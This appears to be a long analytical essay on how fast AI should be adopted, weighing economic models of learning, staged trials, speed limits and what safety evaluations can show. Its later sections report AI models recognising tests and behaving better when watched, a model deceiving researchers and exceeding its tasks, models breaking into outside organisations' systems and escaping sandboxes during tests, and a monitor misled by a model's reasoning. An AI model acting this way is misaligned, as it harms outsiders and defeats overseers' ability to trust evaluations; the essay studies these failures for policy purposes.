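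Every year without a disaster makes it less likely that the technology is dangerous. Suppose the initial chance of danger is 20%, and a dangerous technology causes a disaster at a rate of 0.2 a year, or after five years on average. The initial odds of danger are 20 to 80, or 0.25. A dangerous technology would cause no disaster for five years with probability e^(−0.2 × 5), or 37%, so five years without one reduce the odds to 0.25 × 0.37 = 0.092, which is a probability of 8.4%.

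In this model, people learn equally fast whether every industry uses the technology or none does. Acemoglu and Lensman assume this partly for simplicity, but they also argue that people can gradually recognize many misuses without widespread adoption. The planner should let an industry switch once

extra output now > μ × λ × η × loss if stuck,

where μ is the current probability of danger, λ is the yearly disaster rate if the technology is dangerous, and η is the chance that the industry can't switch back.

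In the paper's example, μ starts at 20%, λ is 0.05 and η is one half, so the yearly chance of getting stuck in a disaster is 0.5%. After 40 years without a disaster, it falls to 0.08%. The damage ranges from one to five times an industry's output. The old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by either 2.6% or 3.8%. The table applies the paper's formula to these figures.

| Quiet years | Chance of danger | Industries that should have switched, 2.6% growth | Industries that should have switched, 3.8% growth |
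|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | 0% | under 1% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

Adoption is slow at first and then accelerates. Each time the probability of danger halves, an industry can risk roughly twice as much damage, so later good news leads more industries to adopt AI than earlier good news did.

The technology that improves faster should spread more slowly after the first couple of decades, because its potential damage also grows faster. Its distant benefits are also so large that a few years' delay hardly reduces their total value.

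This second result holds only under narrow conditions. The damage must exceed the technology's own output; when the harm is smaller, faster improvement favors faster adoption. The technology must also grow more slowly than the rate at which people discount the future, here 4% a year, so the model doesn't apply to the 30% growth that Growiec and Prettner consider. The model also assumes that waiting reduces only output, whereas in Bostrom's model people die during the delay, and later growth can't make up for those deaths.

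Companies left to themselves would switch to AI too early, because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with companies that count a harm of four times output as two times output, and a harm of nine times output as three. With the paper's other figures, such companies would finish switching about 13 years too early at 2.6% growth and 19 years too early at 3.8%. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest one remedy is to let low-risk industries use AI freely and keep it out of the others until a set date.

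### When people learn only by using AI

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, changes the assumption about learning. In his model, a danger can come to light only if people use AI, and the chance that it does is proportional to how much they use it. (Joshua Gans is a different economist from Li Gan, whose model of pacing appeared above.)

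Suppose the disaster rate of 0.2 a year applies only at full use and falls in proportion as people use AI less. After five years at full use without a disaster, the probability of danger is again 8.4%. At half use the rate is 0.1, and five years without a disaster reduce the probability only to 13%. With no use at all, it stays at 20% however long people wait.

Whether this favors faster adoption depends on whether people can stop using AI. Gans's model has two periods, and the following numbers fit its structure. Using AI throughout the economy brings a benefit of 1 per period, but does 4 units of damage if AI is dangerous. Both periods count equally. If half the economy uses a dangerous AI in the first period, people have a 50% chance of discovering the danger before the second. The table shows how much of the economy should use AI in the first period.

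| Chance of danger | Nothing to learn | Learning by doing, reversible | Learning by doing, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | 100% | 100% | 67% |
| 28% | none | 100% | 43% |
| 35% | none | 100% | none |
| 45% | none | none | none |

(The 2024 draft misprints the formula for partial use, so these figures come directly from the payoffs.)

If the chance that AI is dangerous is 28%, full use loses 0.12 on average in the first period. But it reveals whether AI is safe, and in the 72% of cases where it is, people keep the benefit of 1 in the second period. The total is 0.72 − 0.12 = 0.6, so the information is worth the expected loss in the first period. If people can't stop using AI, full use loses 0.24 over the two periods, because a dangerous AI goes on doing damage after they discover the danger. In that case, using AI in 43% of the economy gives a gain of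 only 0.03.

The prospect of learning makes an optimist more cautious when adoption is irreversible, and can make a mild pessimist bolder. If the information comes from laboratories rather than from use, learning is no longer a reason to use AI. The prospect of learning then has no effect on a reversible choice, but makes an optimist slower to adopt AI when the choice is irreversible, as in Acemoglu and Lensman's model.

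According to Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, real-world learning turns the precautionary argument "on its head". That is too strong, given what happens to the optimist who can't reverse her choice. The abstract of the published version, Gans (2025), makes the more careful claim that learning by doing *generally* favors faster adoption, and more so if adoption is potentially reversible. In a business magazine article, *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) recommended running more small-scale experiments while it is still possible to limit the damage, instead of pausing.

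Gans mainly considers harms such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, which he thinks resemble those of earlier information technology. His argument is strong for these harms, but it is about the use of AI, whereas a halt or a pace limit mainly restricts the development of stronger systems. People could go on learning from existing AI during a halt, but they would miss experience with the next generation. How much that matters depends on whether lessons from today's systems carry over to stronger ones. In Gans's model, whether they carry over also affects the best time for a pause.

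Gans's argument is a weaker objection to Yudkowsky and Soares than to other advocates of a halt. They are already confident that superintelligence would be deadly, and they want time to make researchers more capable. Someone who puts the danger at 20% and wants a pause to find out whether that estimate is right has to explain what she would learn in five years of waiting.

### Testing on a small group first

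Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, study a developer who can release a system to a limited number of people before deciding on a general release. If k users are enough to guarantee an answer about its harms, a trial with n users provides one with probability

(n / k)^α,

where α is between 0 and 1. Suppose k is one million and α is one half. A trial with 10,000 users, 1% of the number needed for certainty, then has a 10% chance of providing an answer, and one with 250,000 has a 50% chance.

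Much of the disagreement about learning is over the value of α. If α is close to 0, a few testers can find out almost everything, as in a laboratory, whereas if it is close to 1, information grows in proportion to use, as Gans assumes.

The best size for the trial depends on the ratio of the information's future benefit to the expected net harm of giving one more person access. If α is one half and certainty requires including the whole population, the trial should include 4% of people when this ratio is 0.4, 25% when it is 1, and everyone when it is 2 or more.

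Guerreiro and colleagues argue that taxes, which economists usually prefer for harmful products, work badly when developers and regulators disagree about the danger. A developer who is sure that his system is harmless won't worry about paying for damage later. The regulator could charge for expected damage in advance, but the right charge depends on the developer's beliefs, and the developer can lower it by pretending to be pessimistic. They therefore want the regulator to limit the number of users in the trial and then approve or forbid a general release. In their model, this produces the best possible result without anyone having to know the developer's beliefs.

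In the 2023 version, Guerreiro and colleagues found that neither compulsory testing nor regulatory approval was sufficient, and recommended combining testing with liability for harm. Liability is less effective in the newer model because the AI developers in it are optimistic.

Some companies and regulators already work this way. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave a restricted group access to its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 to learn about the risks before a wider release. In finance, more than 50 regulators have let companies try out products on a limited number of customers since Britain's Financial Conduct Authority introduced the idea in 2015.

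Two features of the model may make trials look better than they are for AI. First, the short-run harm seen in a trial can differ from the long-run harm, but these errors average out to zero. If a harm always took ten years to appear, every short trial would be too reassuring. Second, the developer can withdraw the system after the trial. When he can't, Guerreiro and colleagues let the regulator only allow or forbid the release. This leaves out the choice of Gans's mild pessimist, who accepts a small irreversible step to learn whether to take a bigger one.

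### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines learning by waiting with learning by doing. In each period, a company decides how far to scale up a technology, by developing it further or deploying it more widely, and can't scale back down. The company may learn from the scale it has reached, from the passing of time, or only from the two together, as when a side effect appears years after many people have started using a product.

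An *adaptive speed limit* is a cap on the scale the company may reach in each period. The regulator raises the cap after good news and leaves it unchanged after bad news. She imposes no tax below the cap, and the company may go as slowly as it likes. She sets the cap at the scale she would choose if she were running the project herself with the information she has.

The regulator doesn't know what the company has learned privately or exactly how much risk it is willing to take. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove in their first theorem that no tax, subsidy, fixed cap or mixture of these guarantees society a better average result in the worst case than the adaptive speed limit does.

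A numerical example illustrates the idea of the proof. In the first example of irreversible choice, the technology is worth 10 to society if it is safe and −100 if it is dangerous. Suppose the company would also gain 10 if the technology is safe, but would bear only 20 of the damage if it is dangerous. If the choice is between now and never, society should go ahead when the chance of danger is below 9.1%, but the company will want to go ahead when that chance is below 33%.

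The company might know nothing that the regulator doesn't, and then no rule can do better than letting her run the project herself, so no rule can guarantee more than that. The speed limit always does at least as well. If the company goes right up to the cap, the result is the one she would have chosen. If it stops short, it must have private information that makes holding back worthwhile even though it bears only a fifth of the damage. Society then has even more reason to hold back, so the result is better than the one she would have chosen.

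Other rules offer the same guarantee, such as paying the company to scale up as far as the cap. But the regulator would later want to cancel the payments, because without them the company would stop sooner on learning something bad. The second theorem states that, of the rules with the best guarantee, the adaptive speed limit is the only one she would never have reason to replace partway through. The theorem requires that the technology's scale can take only a finite number of values.

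Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, show why a hard cap is needed. They describe a state of *weak optimism*, in which a company grows more confident with every year that passes without a disaster, but not confident enough to justify its actions. Suppose the chance of danger in the example starts at 40% and falls as time passes without a disaster, and that disasters occur at a rate of 0.2 a year if the danger is real. The company will be ready to go ahead after about a year and a half, but the chance of danger won't fall below society's threshold for nine and a half years. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has argued that the best way to make AI safe is to release it gradually and learn from experience. Koh and Sanguanmoo reply that without strict regulation, a little learning can produce worse results than none.

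The theorems depend heavily on the company being more willing to take risks than society and at least as well informed as the regulator. If it were more cautious than society, it might stop too soon, and a cap can't make it go faster. The company also starts with the same beliefs as the regulator, unlike the stubbornly optimistic developers that Guerreiro and colleagues describe. Finally, the model has only one company. When one of several AI companies holds back because of something it has learned, its competitors may carry on, and the cap may not apply to foreign rivals.

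The theorems also don't determine how high the cap should be. To set it, the regulator has to estimate how much she will learn by waiting and how much by using AI, and Acemoglu and Lensman disagree with Gans about this. The cap can start near zero and rise over time if she will learn mostly by waiting, but if she will learn mostly from use, a cap that low would keep her from learning much.

Slowing down can be worthwhile even if nobody learns whether the technology is dangerous, because it gives people time to make it safer. Koh and Sanguanmoo extend their model to include this benefit, assuming that harms are no easier to fix at a large scale than at a small one. An adaptive speed limit is still the best rule in the extended model, but the limit also depends on the pace of safety work. Among the AI Futures Project's options for pacing, a ceiling on risk comes closest to an adaptive limit,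 since assessors would revise their estimates as they learned more.

### Why a quiet record can mislead

In 2023, many prominent people signed a letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Koh and Sanguanmoo consider the call premature in hindsight, because the more powerful systems built since then have not done significant harm and continued scaling has taught people a lot about them. The second reason is better than the first, because a period without significant harm is weak evidence of safety if a dangerous technology could easily have gone that long without causing any.

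Five years without a disaster reduced the chance of danger from 20% to 8.4% because a dangerous technology would have had a 63% chance of causing one in that time. If the disaster rate were 0.01 a year instead of 0.2, the same five years would reduce the chance of danger only to 19.2%. And if AI becomes dangerous only above some level of ability that nobody has reached, a record without disasters is equally likely whether or not danger lies ahead, so the chance stays at 20%. Advocates of a halt think this is true of superintelligence.

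There is a further problem if the disaster is extinction and using AI causes it. The chance of extinction over the five years is 20% × 63%, or 12.6%. People who reach the end of the period can correctly say the chance that AI is dangerous has fallen from 20% to 8.4%, but running the risk has not made anyone safer. The chance is lower only because most of the cases in which AI was dangerous have already ended in disaster.

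Experience with AI is useful only if it gives people warnings they can act on. The case for learning by doing is much stronger if a dangerous AI causes smaller incidents first. Suppose one in 20 first incidents is fatal. Five years of full use would then carry a 0.6% chance of extinction without warning and a 12% chance of a warning that people survive. Learning by doing might be worth the risk if people always stop in time after a warning, but if every first incident is fatal or people ignore the warnings, it exposes them to the danger without helping them avoid it.

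### Which dangers appear early

A small group of experts can discover some dangers through testing, such as whether a model helps people design a pathogen or break into computers, because these depend on what the model can do and hardly at all on how many people have it. For these abilities, α is close to 0 and the case for testing before release is strong. Formal safety tests have limits, though, especially if a system behaves differently when it detects that it is being observed.

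Other dangers appear gradually as use grows, and Gans's advice suits them well. Driverless cars make mistakes one at a time, and a company that sees the injury rate rise can take its cars off the road. Epic's sepsis tool is another example, since its failures became apparent only when hospitals used it.

Many social effects appear only after many people have used a technology for a long time. Gans points out that researchers can identify a system's direct effects in a laboratory, but not the effects that arise once everybody has adapted to it. A new social media algorithm may seem harmless in a short test and still change how people behave after millions have used it for years. Generative AI might discourage students by making their work harder to assess, or help them later by giving each one personal lessons. A trial in one classroom can't show which effect is larger, and by the time the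 answer is clear, it may be difficult to reverse course. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of schools that discover chatbots harm learning but can no longer get rid of them.

An AI takeover doesn't fit any of these patterns neatly. Testers might find some of the necessary abilities in advance, and weaker systems might make clumsy attempts first. The attacks on outside computers by OpenAI agents, which helped persuade Amodei that development must slow down, may have been a warning of this sort. But a small trial can't directly show whether a system would use its abilities against people once it had a real chance of success, because the trial doesn't give it that chance.

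### How to tell which model is right

Researchers could start by recording, for each harm that AI has already done, who noticed it first, how many people were using the system by then, and how long it had been since release. If testers found most of the serious problems before release, small trials are informative and there is little need for wide use. If problems came to light roughly in proportion to use, Gans's assumption is closer to the truth. If they appeared only after years of wide use, both short trials and long pauses will miss a great deal. The record would be biased toward harms that are easy to see, so researchers would have to look just as hard for harms in little-used systems.

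Staged releases could provide better evidence, because a company can compare what it finds at each stage. If the first 1% of users reveal 90% of the serious problems that eventually turn up, a small trial is nearly as good as a full release for finding them. But if every tenfold increase in users brings new kinds of problems, passing one stage is weak evidence about the next, and a regulator should raise the cap on users in smaller steps.

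Comparing countries is harder, because they learn from one another. A country that keeps AI out of its schools can still learn from what happens elsewhere just by waiting, as in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, where information arrives with time alone. Gans notes that this kind of spillover usually leads to too little experimentation overall. Because of it, evidence from one cautious country also can't show how much the world would learn during a global halt, when there would be no other country to learn from.

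For the worst dangers, the most useful figure would be the number of minor incidents for each major one. To calculate it, companies would have to report near misses, including those inside their own laboratories. If serious failures of control usually follow several smaller ones with the same cause, developers can learn from the smaller ones and stop in time. If serious failures happen without smaller ones first, a year without incidents is weak evidence of safety, and a regulator should raise the cap only when she has another reason to think the next system is safe.

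## What safety tests can tell a decision-maker

A regulator who raises a cap only when the next system seems safe needs evidence about that system, and most of that evidence comes from safety evaluations. Before a release, developers and outside testers give a system tasks and record what it does. Capability evaluations measure what it can do, such as finding weaknesses in software. Alignment evaluations look for harmful tendencies, such as deceiving users or breaking rules to finish a task. Both work like diagnostic tests, so a decision-maker needs to know how often their results are wrong.

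### Accuracy without confirmed cases

An AI evaluation's sensitivity would be the share of dangerous systems that fail it, and its specificity would be the share of safe systems that pass. Doctors measure these figures by comparing a test with a more reliable one. They know how often an exercise electrocardiogram misses heart disease because they have also examined patients' arteries directly.

Nobody can measure how accurately a safety test predicts catastrophic behavior. No AI system has caused a catastrophe, so researchers have no confirmed cases to check the test's sensitivity against. They have no confirmed safe systems either, because a system that has done no serious harm so far might still do some in a new situation.

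Researchers can instead create the fault on purpose. Anthropic trained a version of its Claude Opus 4.8 model to cheat on tasks, then put it in a simplified simulation of the attack by OpenAI's agents that had alarmed Amodei. The altered model carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while eight ordinary Claude models never did. If runs are independent, the chance of seeing no attack from the altered model in ten runs is less than 1%. But this sensitivity is for a fault that researchers had created and knew to look for, and one that arises by accident may be harder to find. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also draws on experience with deliberately bad training, and concludes from it only that severe hidden misalignment is "somewhat unlikely".

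Tests can also miss rare behavior. A model that does harm in 2% of runs would still have about a 5% chance of doing none in 150 test runs. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, internal monitoring caught a few kinds of misbehavior, such as working around safety controls, in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it checked. At a rate of exactly 0.01%, such behavior would have a 1.5% chance of appearing in 150 runs, but it would occur about 100 times in every million runs.

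### What repeated passes would show

Bostrom assumes values for the missing accuracy figures. In the version of his timing model that includes tests, the chance that a newly built system would cause a catastrophe is 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Developers don't know which, and Bostrom treats all seven as equally likely. The system fails each test with a probability equal to its risk, so one with a 20% risk fails one test in five on average.

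Take a system that nobody changes between tests. Its average risk is 50% at the start. After each pass, Bayes' theorem multiplies the probability of every risk level r by 1 − r and rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. The average risk after n passes is therefore

Σ r(1 − r)ⁿ / Σ (1 − r)ⁿ,

where both sums run over the seven levels. For one pass this is 0.685 / 3.5, or 20%. The table follows from Bostrom's assumptions, though he doesn't work out this case himself.

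| Passes in a row | Chance that risk is 1% or 5% | Chance that risk is 20% | Chance that risk is 50% | Chance that risk is 80% or more | Average risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29% | 14% | 14% | 43% | 50% |
| 1 | 55% | 23% | 14% | 7% | 20% |
| 2 | 67% | 23% | 9% | 2% | 12% |
| 3 | 74% | 21% | 5% | 0.3% | 9% |
| 10 | 93% | 7% | 0.1% | 0% | 4% |

Three passes almost rule out the worst systems, but a 20% risk remains more likely than it was before testing. Each pass does little to distinguish one moderate risk from another, because moderately dangerous systems usually pass too. It takes six passes to double the odds of a 10% risk relative to a 20% risk, and 17 to double the odds of a 1% risk relative to a 5% risk.

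How useful such tests are therefore depends on how much risk the decision-maker would accept. Under Bostrom's simple formula, with safety progress of 10% a year, a launch is worthwhile once the risk is below 19%, which two passes are enough to achieve. Binder's goal of protecting humanity's future requires a risk of about 1%, and even ten passes leave it far above that. No number of passes can bring the average risk below 1%, because that is the lowest risk level in the model.

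A failure is stronger evidence when people expect a pass. If the system fails its first test, the average risk rises from 50% to 80%. If it fails after three passes, the risk nearly triples, from 9% to 26%.

In Bostrom's full model, researchers keep making the system safer and test it again each time they have cut its risk by another fifth. On the schedule of safety progress described earlier, the first two tests come after about ten weeks and seven months, and the third after about a year and a half. If the system passes the first two, its average risk is 13%, compared with 32% after the same safety work without tests. An unchanged system that passes two tests has a slightly lower average risk, 12%. Safety work lowers the risk of every system, but it also helps dangerous ones pass, so each pass is weaker evidence of safety.

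Bostrom finds that tests make people better off on average. Tests shorten the expected wait in some scenarios and lower the expected risk at launch in others. Under the best policy, developers launch early after repeated passes and keep working after failures. The gains are small in percentage terms, which Bostrom attributes partly to his assumption that tests are infrequent and not very sensitive. He adds that real tests could also show researchers what to fix, which his model doesn't include.

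However, the model includes one optimistic assumption about testing, which is that the system behaves in each test exactly as it would after launch.

### When a model recognizes the test

AI models can often tell a test from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from evaluations and the rest from ordinary use. When one record of each kind was picked at random, the models had rated the evaluation as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model tested did better than the same company's older ones.

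Researchers disagree about how much recognizing a test changes a model's behavior. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model. When researchers suppressed some of the internal signals linked to fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned being tested less often and misbehaved more. A study by the AI company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute, summarized by Bharadwaj, found that openly recognizing a test inflates a model's safety scores. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which models' statements about being tested had little effect on what they did.

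Safety tests are hard to interpret partly because a model may recognize a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined six models whose internal workings are open to researchers. In all six, internal activity distinguished test questions from ordinary ones, yet at least 94% of each model's answers contained no sign of recognition. The internal activity also poorly predicted which answers would mention a test. A study that looks only at what models write could therefore miss most of this recognition.

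The newest models give more reason for concern. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment, which it calls very tentative, in which the model was told in one added sentence that its environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the sentence and 7% with it. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the rate only fell from 57% to 53%. The experiment used one artificial environment, so the size of the drop may not carry over to others. Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 linked recognition of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. However, cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives almost no estimate of whether those choices made the model look safer, or by how much.

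Bostrom's model can include these findings. If a test brings out only half of a system's dangerous behavior, a system with a 20% risk fails one test in ten instead of one in five. Three passes then reduce the average risk from 50% to 24%, instead of to 9%. If the test brings out only a fifth of the dangerous behavior, roughly what peralice's result would imply, three passes reduce the average risk only to 40%.

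Repeated testing helps even less if some systems hide consistently. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the system recognizes every test and passes, however dangerous it is. Three passes bring the average risk down to 26%, but after ten passes it is back up to 28%. The risk rises again because a system that always hides would pass every time, so a long run of passes makes it more likely that the system is hiding. Repeating the same test doesn't solve this, so testers need one that fails in a different way. For example, they can compare a model's behavior with and without cues that it is being tested, or suppress the internal signals that it recognizes a test. The second method requires access to the model's internals, which outside testers may not have.

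Li and colleagues point out that a model that recognizes a test can also look worse than it is, if it treats simulated harm as harmless. Anthropic has found signs of this. In simulated hacking exercises, its newer models did serious harm only after writing, correctly, that their surroundings were fake. Such a failure might be a false alarm, but it might also mean that the model would do real harm whenever it mistook the real world for a simulation.

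Some evaluators have concluded that they can't interpret some safety test results. According to Heidari and colleagues, one outside group declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model too often mentioned that it was being tested.

### A test that stopped a release

In late September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that in internal tests the model ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI had expected it to be much better than the previous version at working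 without human help.

This testing fits what decision analysis recommends, because the result changed what the company did. But the tests caught behavior the researchers could see, so the case is no evidence that they would catch a model that behaved well until after its release.

When an AI system fails a safety test and is kept from the public, nobody will find out whether that decision was correct, so any false alarms stay hidden. Some of the dangers that tests miss will eventually come to light, because systems that pass are released. Over time, developers will learn where their tests were too lenient but almost never where they were too strict. Diagnostic researchers call a similar problem *verification bias*, in which accuracy figures are distorted because only some patients go on to have the definitive test.

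Acting on the result also required a fairly small sacrifice. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #195* (2026) that a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, so OpenAI's customers waited about a month longer than planned for a better model. A company that accepts a one-month delay might not accept a one-year delay, especially if a competitor is about to overtake it.

### Tests that did harm

A biopsy gives doctors information that no scan can, but it can also cause bleeding or infection. AI tests can do harm too. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations during tests. Anthropic later found a fourth incident.

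All four incidents took place in hacking exercises built by the same outside company, in which a model has to retrieve a secret from a target computer. The instructions told the model that it had no internet access, but incorrect settings had left the connection open. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, and it used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. An early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to give up eight times, but the command to stop didn't work. It then broke into an outside system. Only one of the four models, an unreleased one, stopped because it realized that its surroundings were real.

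Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought a model could have reached the internet, and found six harmful runs, or about one in 24,000. A harm that rare would hardly affect a doctor's decision to test one patient, but companies run these tests in huge numbers. The tests also harmed organizations that knew nothing about them, whereas the risk of a biopsy falls mostly on a patient who has agreed to it.

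Anthropic believes that none of this would have happened if its contractor's environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. Isolation may not be enough for more capable systems, though. In July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment. Isolation can also make a test less informative, because a model can more easily recognize a test when its surroundings are more artificial. The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in one of its own tests, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the model took unauthorized actions there too. Testers therefore have to choose between realistic tests that can harm outsiders and safer ones that a model may recognize as tests.

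The incidents also gave evaluators confirmed cases of serious misbehavior, which they usually lack, though these fell far short of catastrophe. Anthropic's tests before release had given no warning of behavior this severe. The company had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. In one it built afterward, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The new test reassuringly ranked the model that had misbehaved as the worst, but its designers already knew which model that was and how it had misbehaved.

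A clean result on a safety test can mislead. In Anthropic's simulated exercises outside cybersecurity, Mythos 5.1 never tried to escape from its restricted environment. But an outside partner testing the same model saw it exploit a flaw in a restricted environment to read files it wasn't supposed to reach. Anthropic rated that incident low in severity.

A second check helps less if both can fail for the same reason. One of Anthropic's automated monitors, which reviews records after the fact, would have flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the package incident. Mythos 5's written reasoning described the internet as simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. When researchers removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

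Even for the search for past incidents, the sensitivity is unknown. After its first scan missed an incident, Anthropic screened about 481 million records and found the same four incidents, with no others as serious. That is encouraging, but a search that catches only half of all incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time.

### Who has promised to act on the results

Bostrom stresses that tests are valuable only if decision-makers are willing and able to act on the results. In his model, a developer who launches without testing causes a catastrophe 50% of the time. If the developer tests the system once, leaves it unchanged, and launches only if it passes, the figure falls to 10%, because half of all systems pass and those have an average risk of 20%. If the developer also launches half of the systems that fail, the figure rises to 30%.

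Retesting can also weaken a commitment. A system with an 80% risk has about a 49% chance of passing at least once in three attempts, so a rule that requires a pass is weak unless it also counts the failures.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy commits the company to regularly evaluate its models against thresholds for catastrophic risk and publish the findings. This helps outsiders judge the company's decisions, but those decisions still depend heavily on how it interprets the results. In one evaluation, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation. The company classified the result as inconclusive because the test had become too easy to be informative and used simulated people as targets. Both objections are sensible, but a threshold hardly binds a company if it can decide after a bad result that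 the test wasn't good enough.

The thresholds can change as well. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report lists updates since the previous report to its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. After the hacking incidents, the company also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", and it released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 with that estimate. That may have been right, since a low risk may be worth accepting. But an outsider can't tell from the words "low" and "very low" how much higher the estimate would have to go to stop a release.

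Commercial pressure is most likely to determine a decision when a test result is ambiguous. While developing Mythos 5, Anthropic trained one version with extra exercises meant to teach it to respect limits and another without them. The version without the exercises scored slightly worse on alignment, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs, and employees found that version much more usable. Anthropic released it, and now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake that probably contributed to the model's misbehavior. A rule that blocks a release only when a test clearly fails would not have prevented this. The company would have needed to decide beforehand how large a drop in safety it would accept for a more useful product, just as the COMET researchers set a limit on extra cancers before their trial.

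Governments have begun to add legal obligations. Anthropic has a separate compliance framework for California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, 2026). These powers let the Commission act on a bad test result, but they don't require it to restrict a model that fails a particular test.

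It is also unclear how far the Commission's powers extend to the tests themselves. The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026) that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. Some lawyers argue that the law's research exemption covers such testing. If they are right, the Commission could keep a dangerous model off the European market but might have no say over how a company tests it before release, when the hacking incidents happened.

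## Where the comparison with medicine breaks down

A doctor who uses the threshold formula has a patient who can refuse treatment. She knows from earlier cases roughly how common the disease is, and from trials how treated patients fare compared with untreated ones. If she decides against an operation, no rival surgeon performs it anyway. People deciding about AI have none of these advantages. Changes to the method can make up for some of these differences, but not all.

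### Risking other people's lives

A man who chooses bypass surgery risks his own life, but a company that launches a superintelligence risks everyone's. Jan Kulveit raised this problem, objecting that the *superintelligence as operation* comparison leaves out the patient's preferences and lets a utilitarian social planner decide whether and when to operate.

Bostrom replied that the patient presumably makes the final decision, and that analyzing the trade-offs can help the patient make it. He thinks one can likewise work out how each choice about AI would affect different interests without first settling who ought to choose. He expects the real decision process to be neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate, so he finds it more useful to ask how people with various interests might want to influence it.

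Bostrom is right that a calculation isn't a decision. A surgeon may not operate on a competent adult who refuses, even if she is sure that the operation would add ten years to his life. The expected benefit is her reason for offering surgery, but she needs his permission to perform it. Bostrom's 97% rule treats the expected benefit as enough to justify a launch, without requiring anyone's permission.

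Eight billion people will never all agree, so individual consent is impossible for any worldwide decision about AI, including a halt. Public health officials face a milder version of this problem when they add chlorine to a city's water, because the people who drink it can't easily opt out. They rely on laws and elected governments for approval, and they keep the risks very small. A planner could borrow both practices by requiring approval from legitimate institutions and setting a maximum chance of death that anyone may impose on others, however large the average gain. The planner would then use the formula only to choose among options below that maximum. The formula doesn't determine what the maximum should be, though, and a limit of 1% would exclude most of the launches that Bostrom's models favor.

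Polls are a poor substitute for consent, but they show what people think of the current pace of AI development. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, reports that in a February 2026 Pew poll, 63% of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly and 2% said too slowly. This is strong evidence against any claim that Americans have agreed to a fast launch. It is much weaker evidence of how they would weigh a stated risk of death against a much longer life, and it doesn't cover people in other countries.

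### Patients with different interests

Even people who cared only about their own lifespans would disagree about the launch date. Bostrom finds that the old, the sick and the poor should prefer an earlier launch than the young, healthy and comfortable. The old and sick may not live to see a later launch, and people whose lives are going badly have less to lose.

His simple timing formula shows how far apart they are. The table uses an initial risk of 50% and safety progress of 10% a year, and varies only a person's life expectancy without superintelligence.

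| Expected years left | Launch once risk is below | Best delay |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 48% | 4 months |
| 40 | 19% | 9.4 years |
| 60 | 13% | 12.7 years |

If the launch came after 12.7 years, the person with 10 years left would probably die before it, and her life expectancy would fall from about 700 years to 350. If it came after four months, the person with 60 years left would have a life expectancy of 720 years instead of about 1,000. The 9.4-year wait that suits the average person is a compromise between people who, as patients, would each choose a different operation.

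One way to settle such conflicts is to give extra weight to the people who are worst off. Bostrom thinks this favors an earlier launch, but he notes that it depends on how one values the additional years in a long life. If seventy years were a full life and further years added little, the young would have the stronger claim, because an early launch could deprive them of the full life that the old have already had. The best launch date would then be much later.

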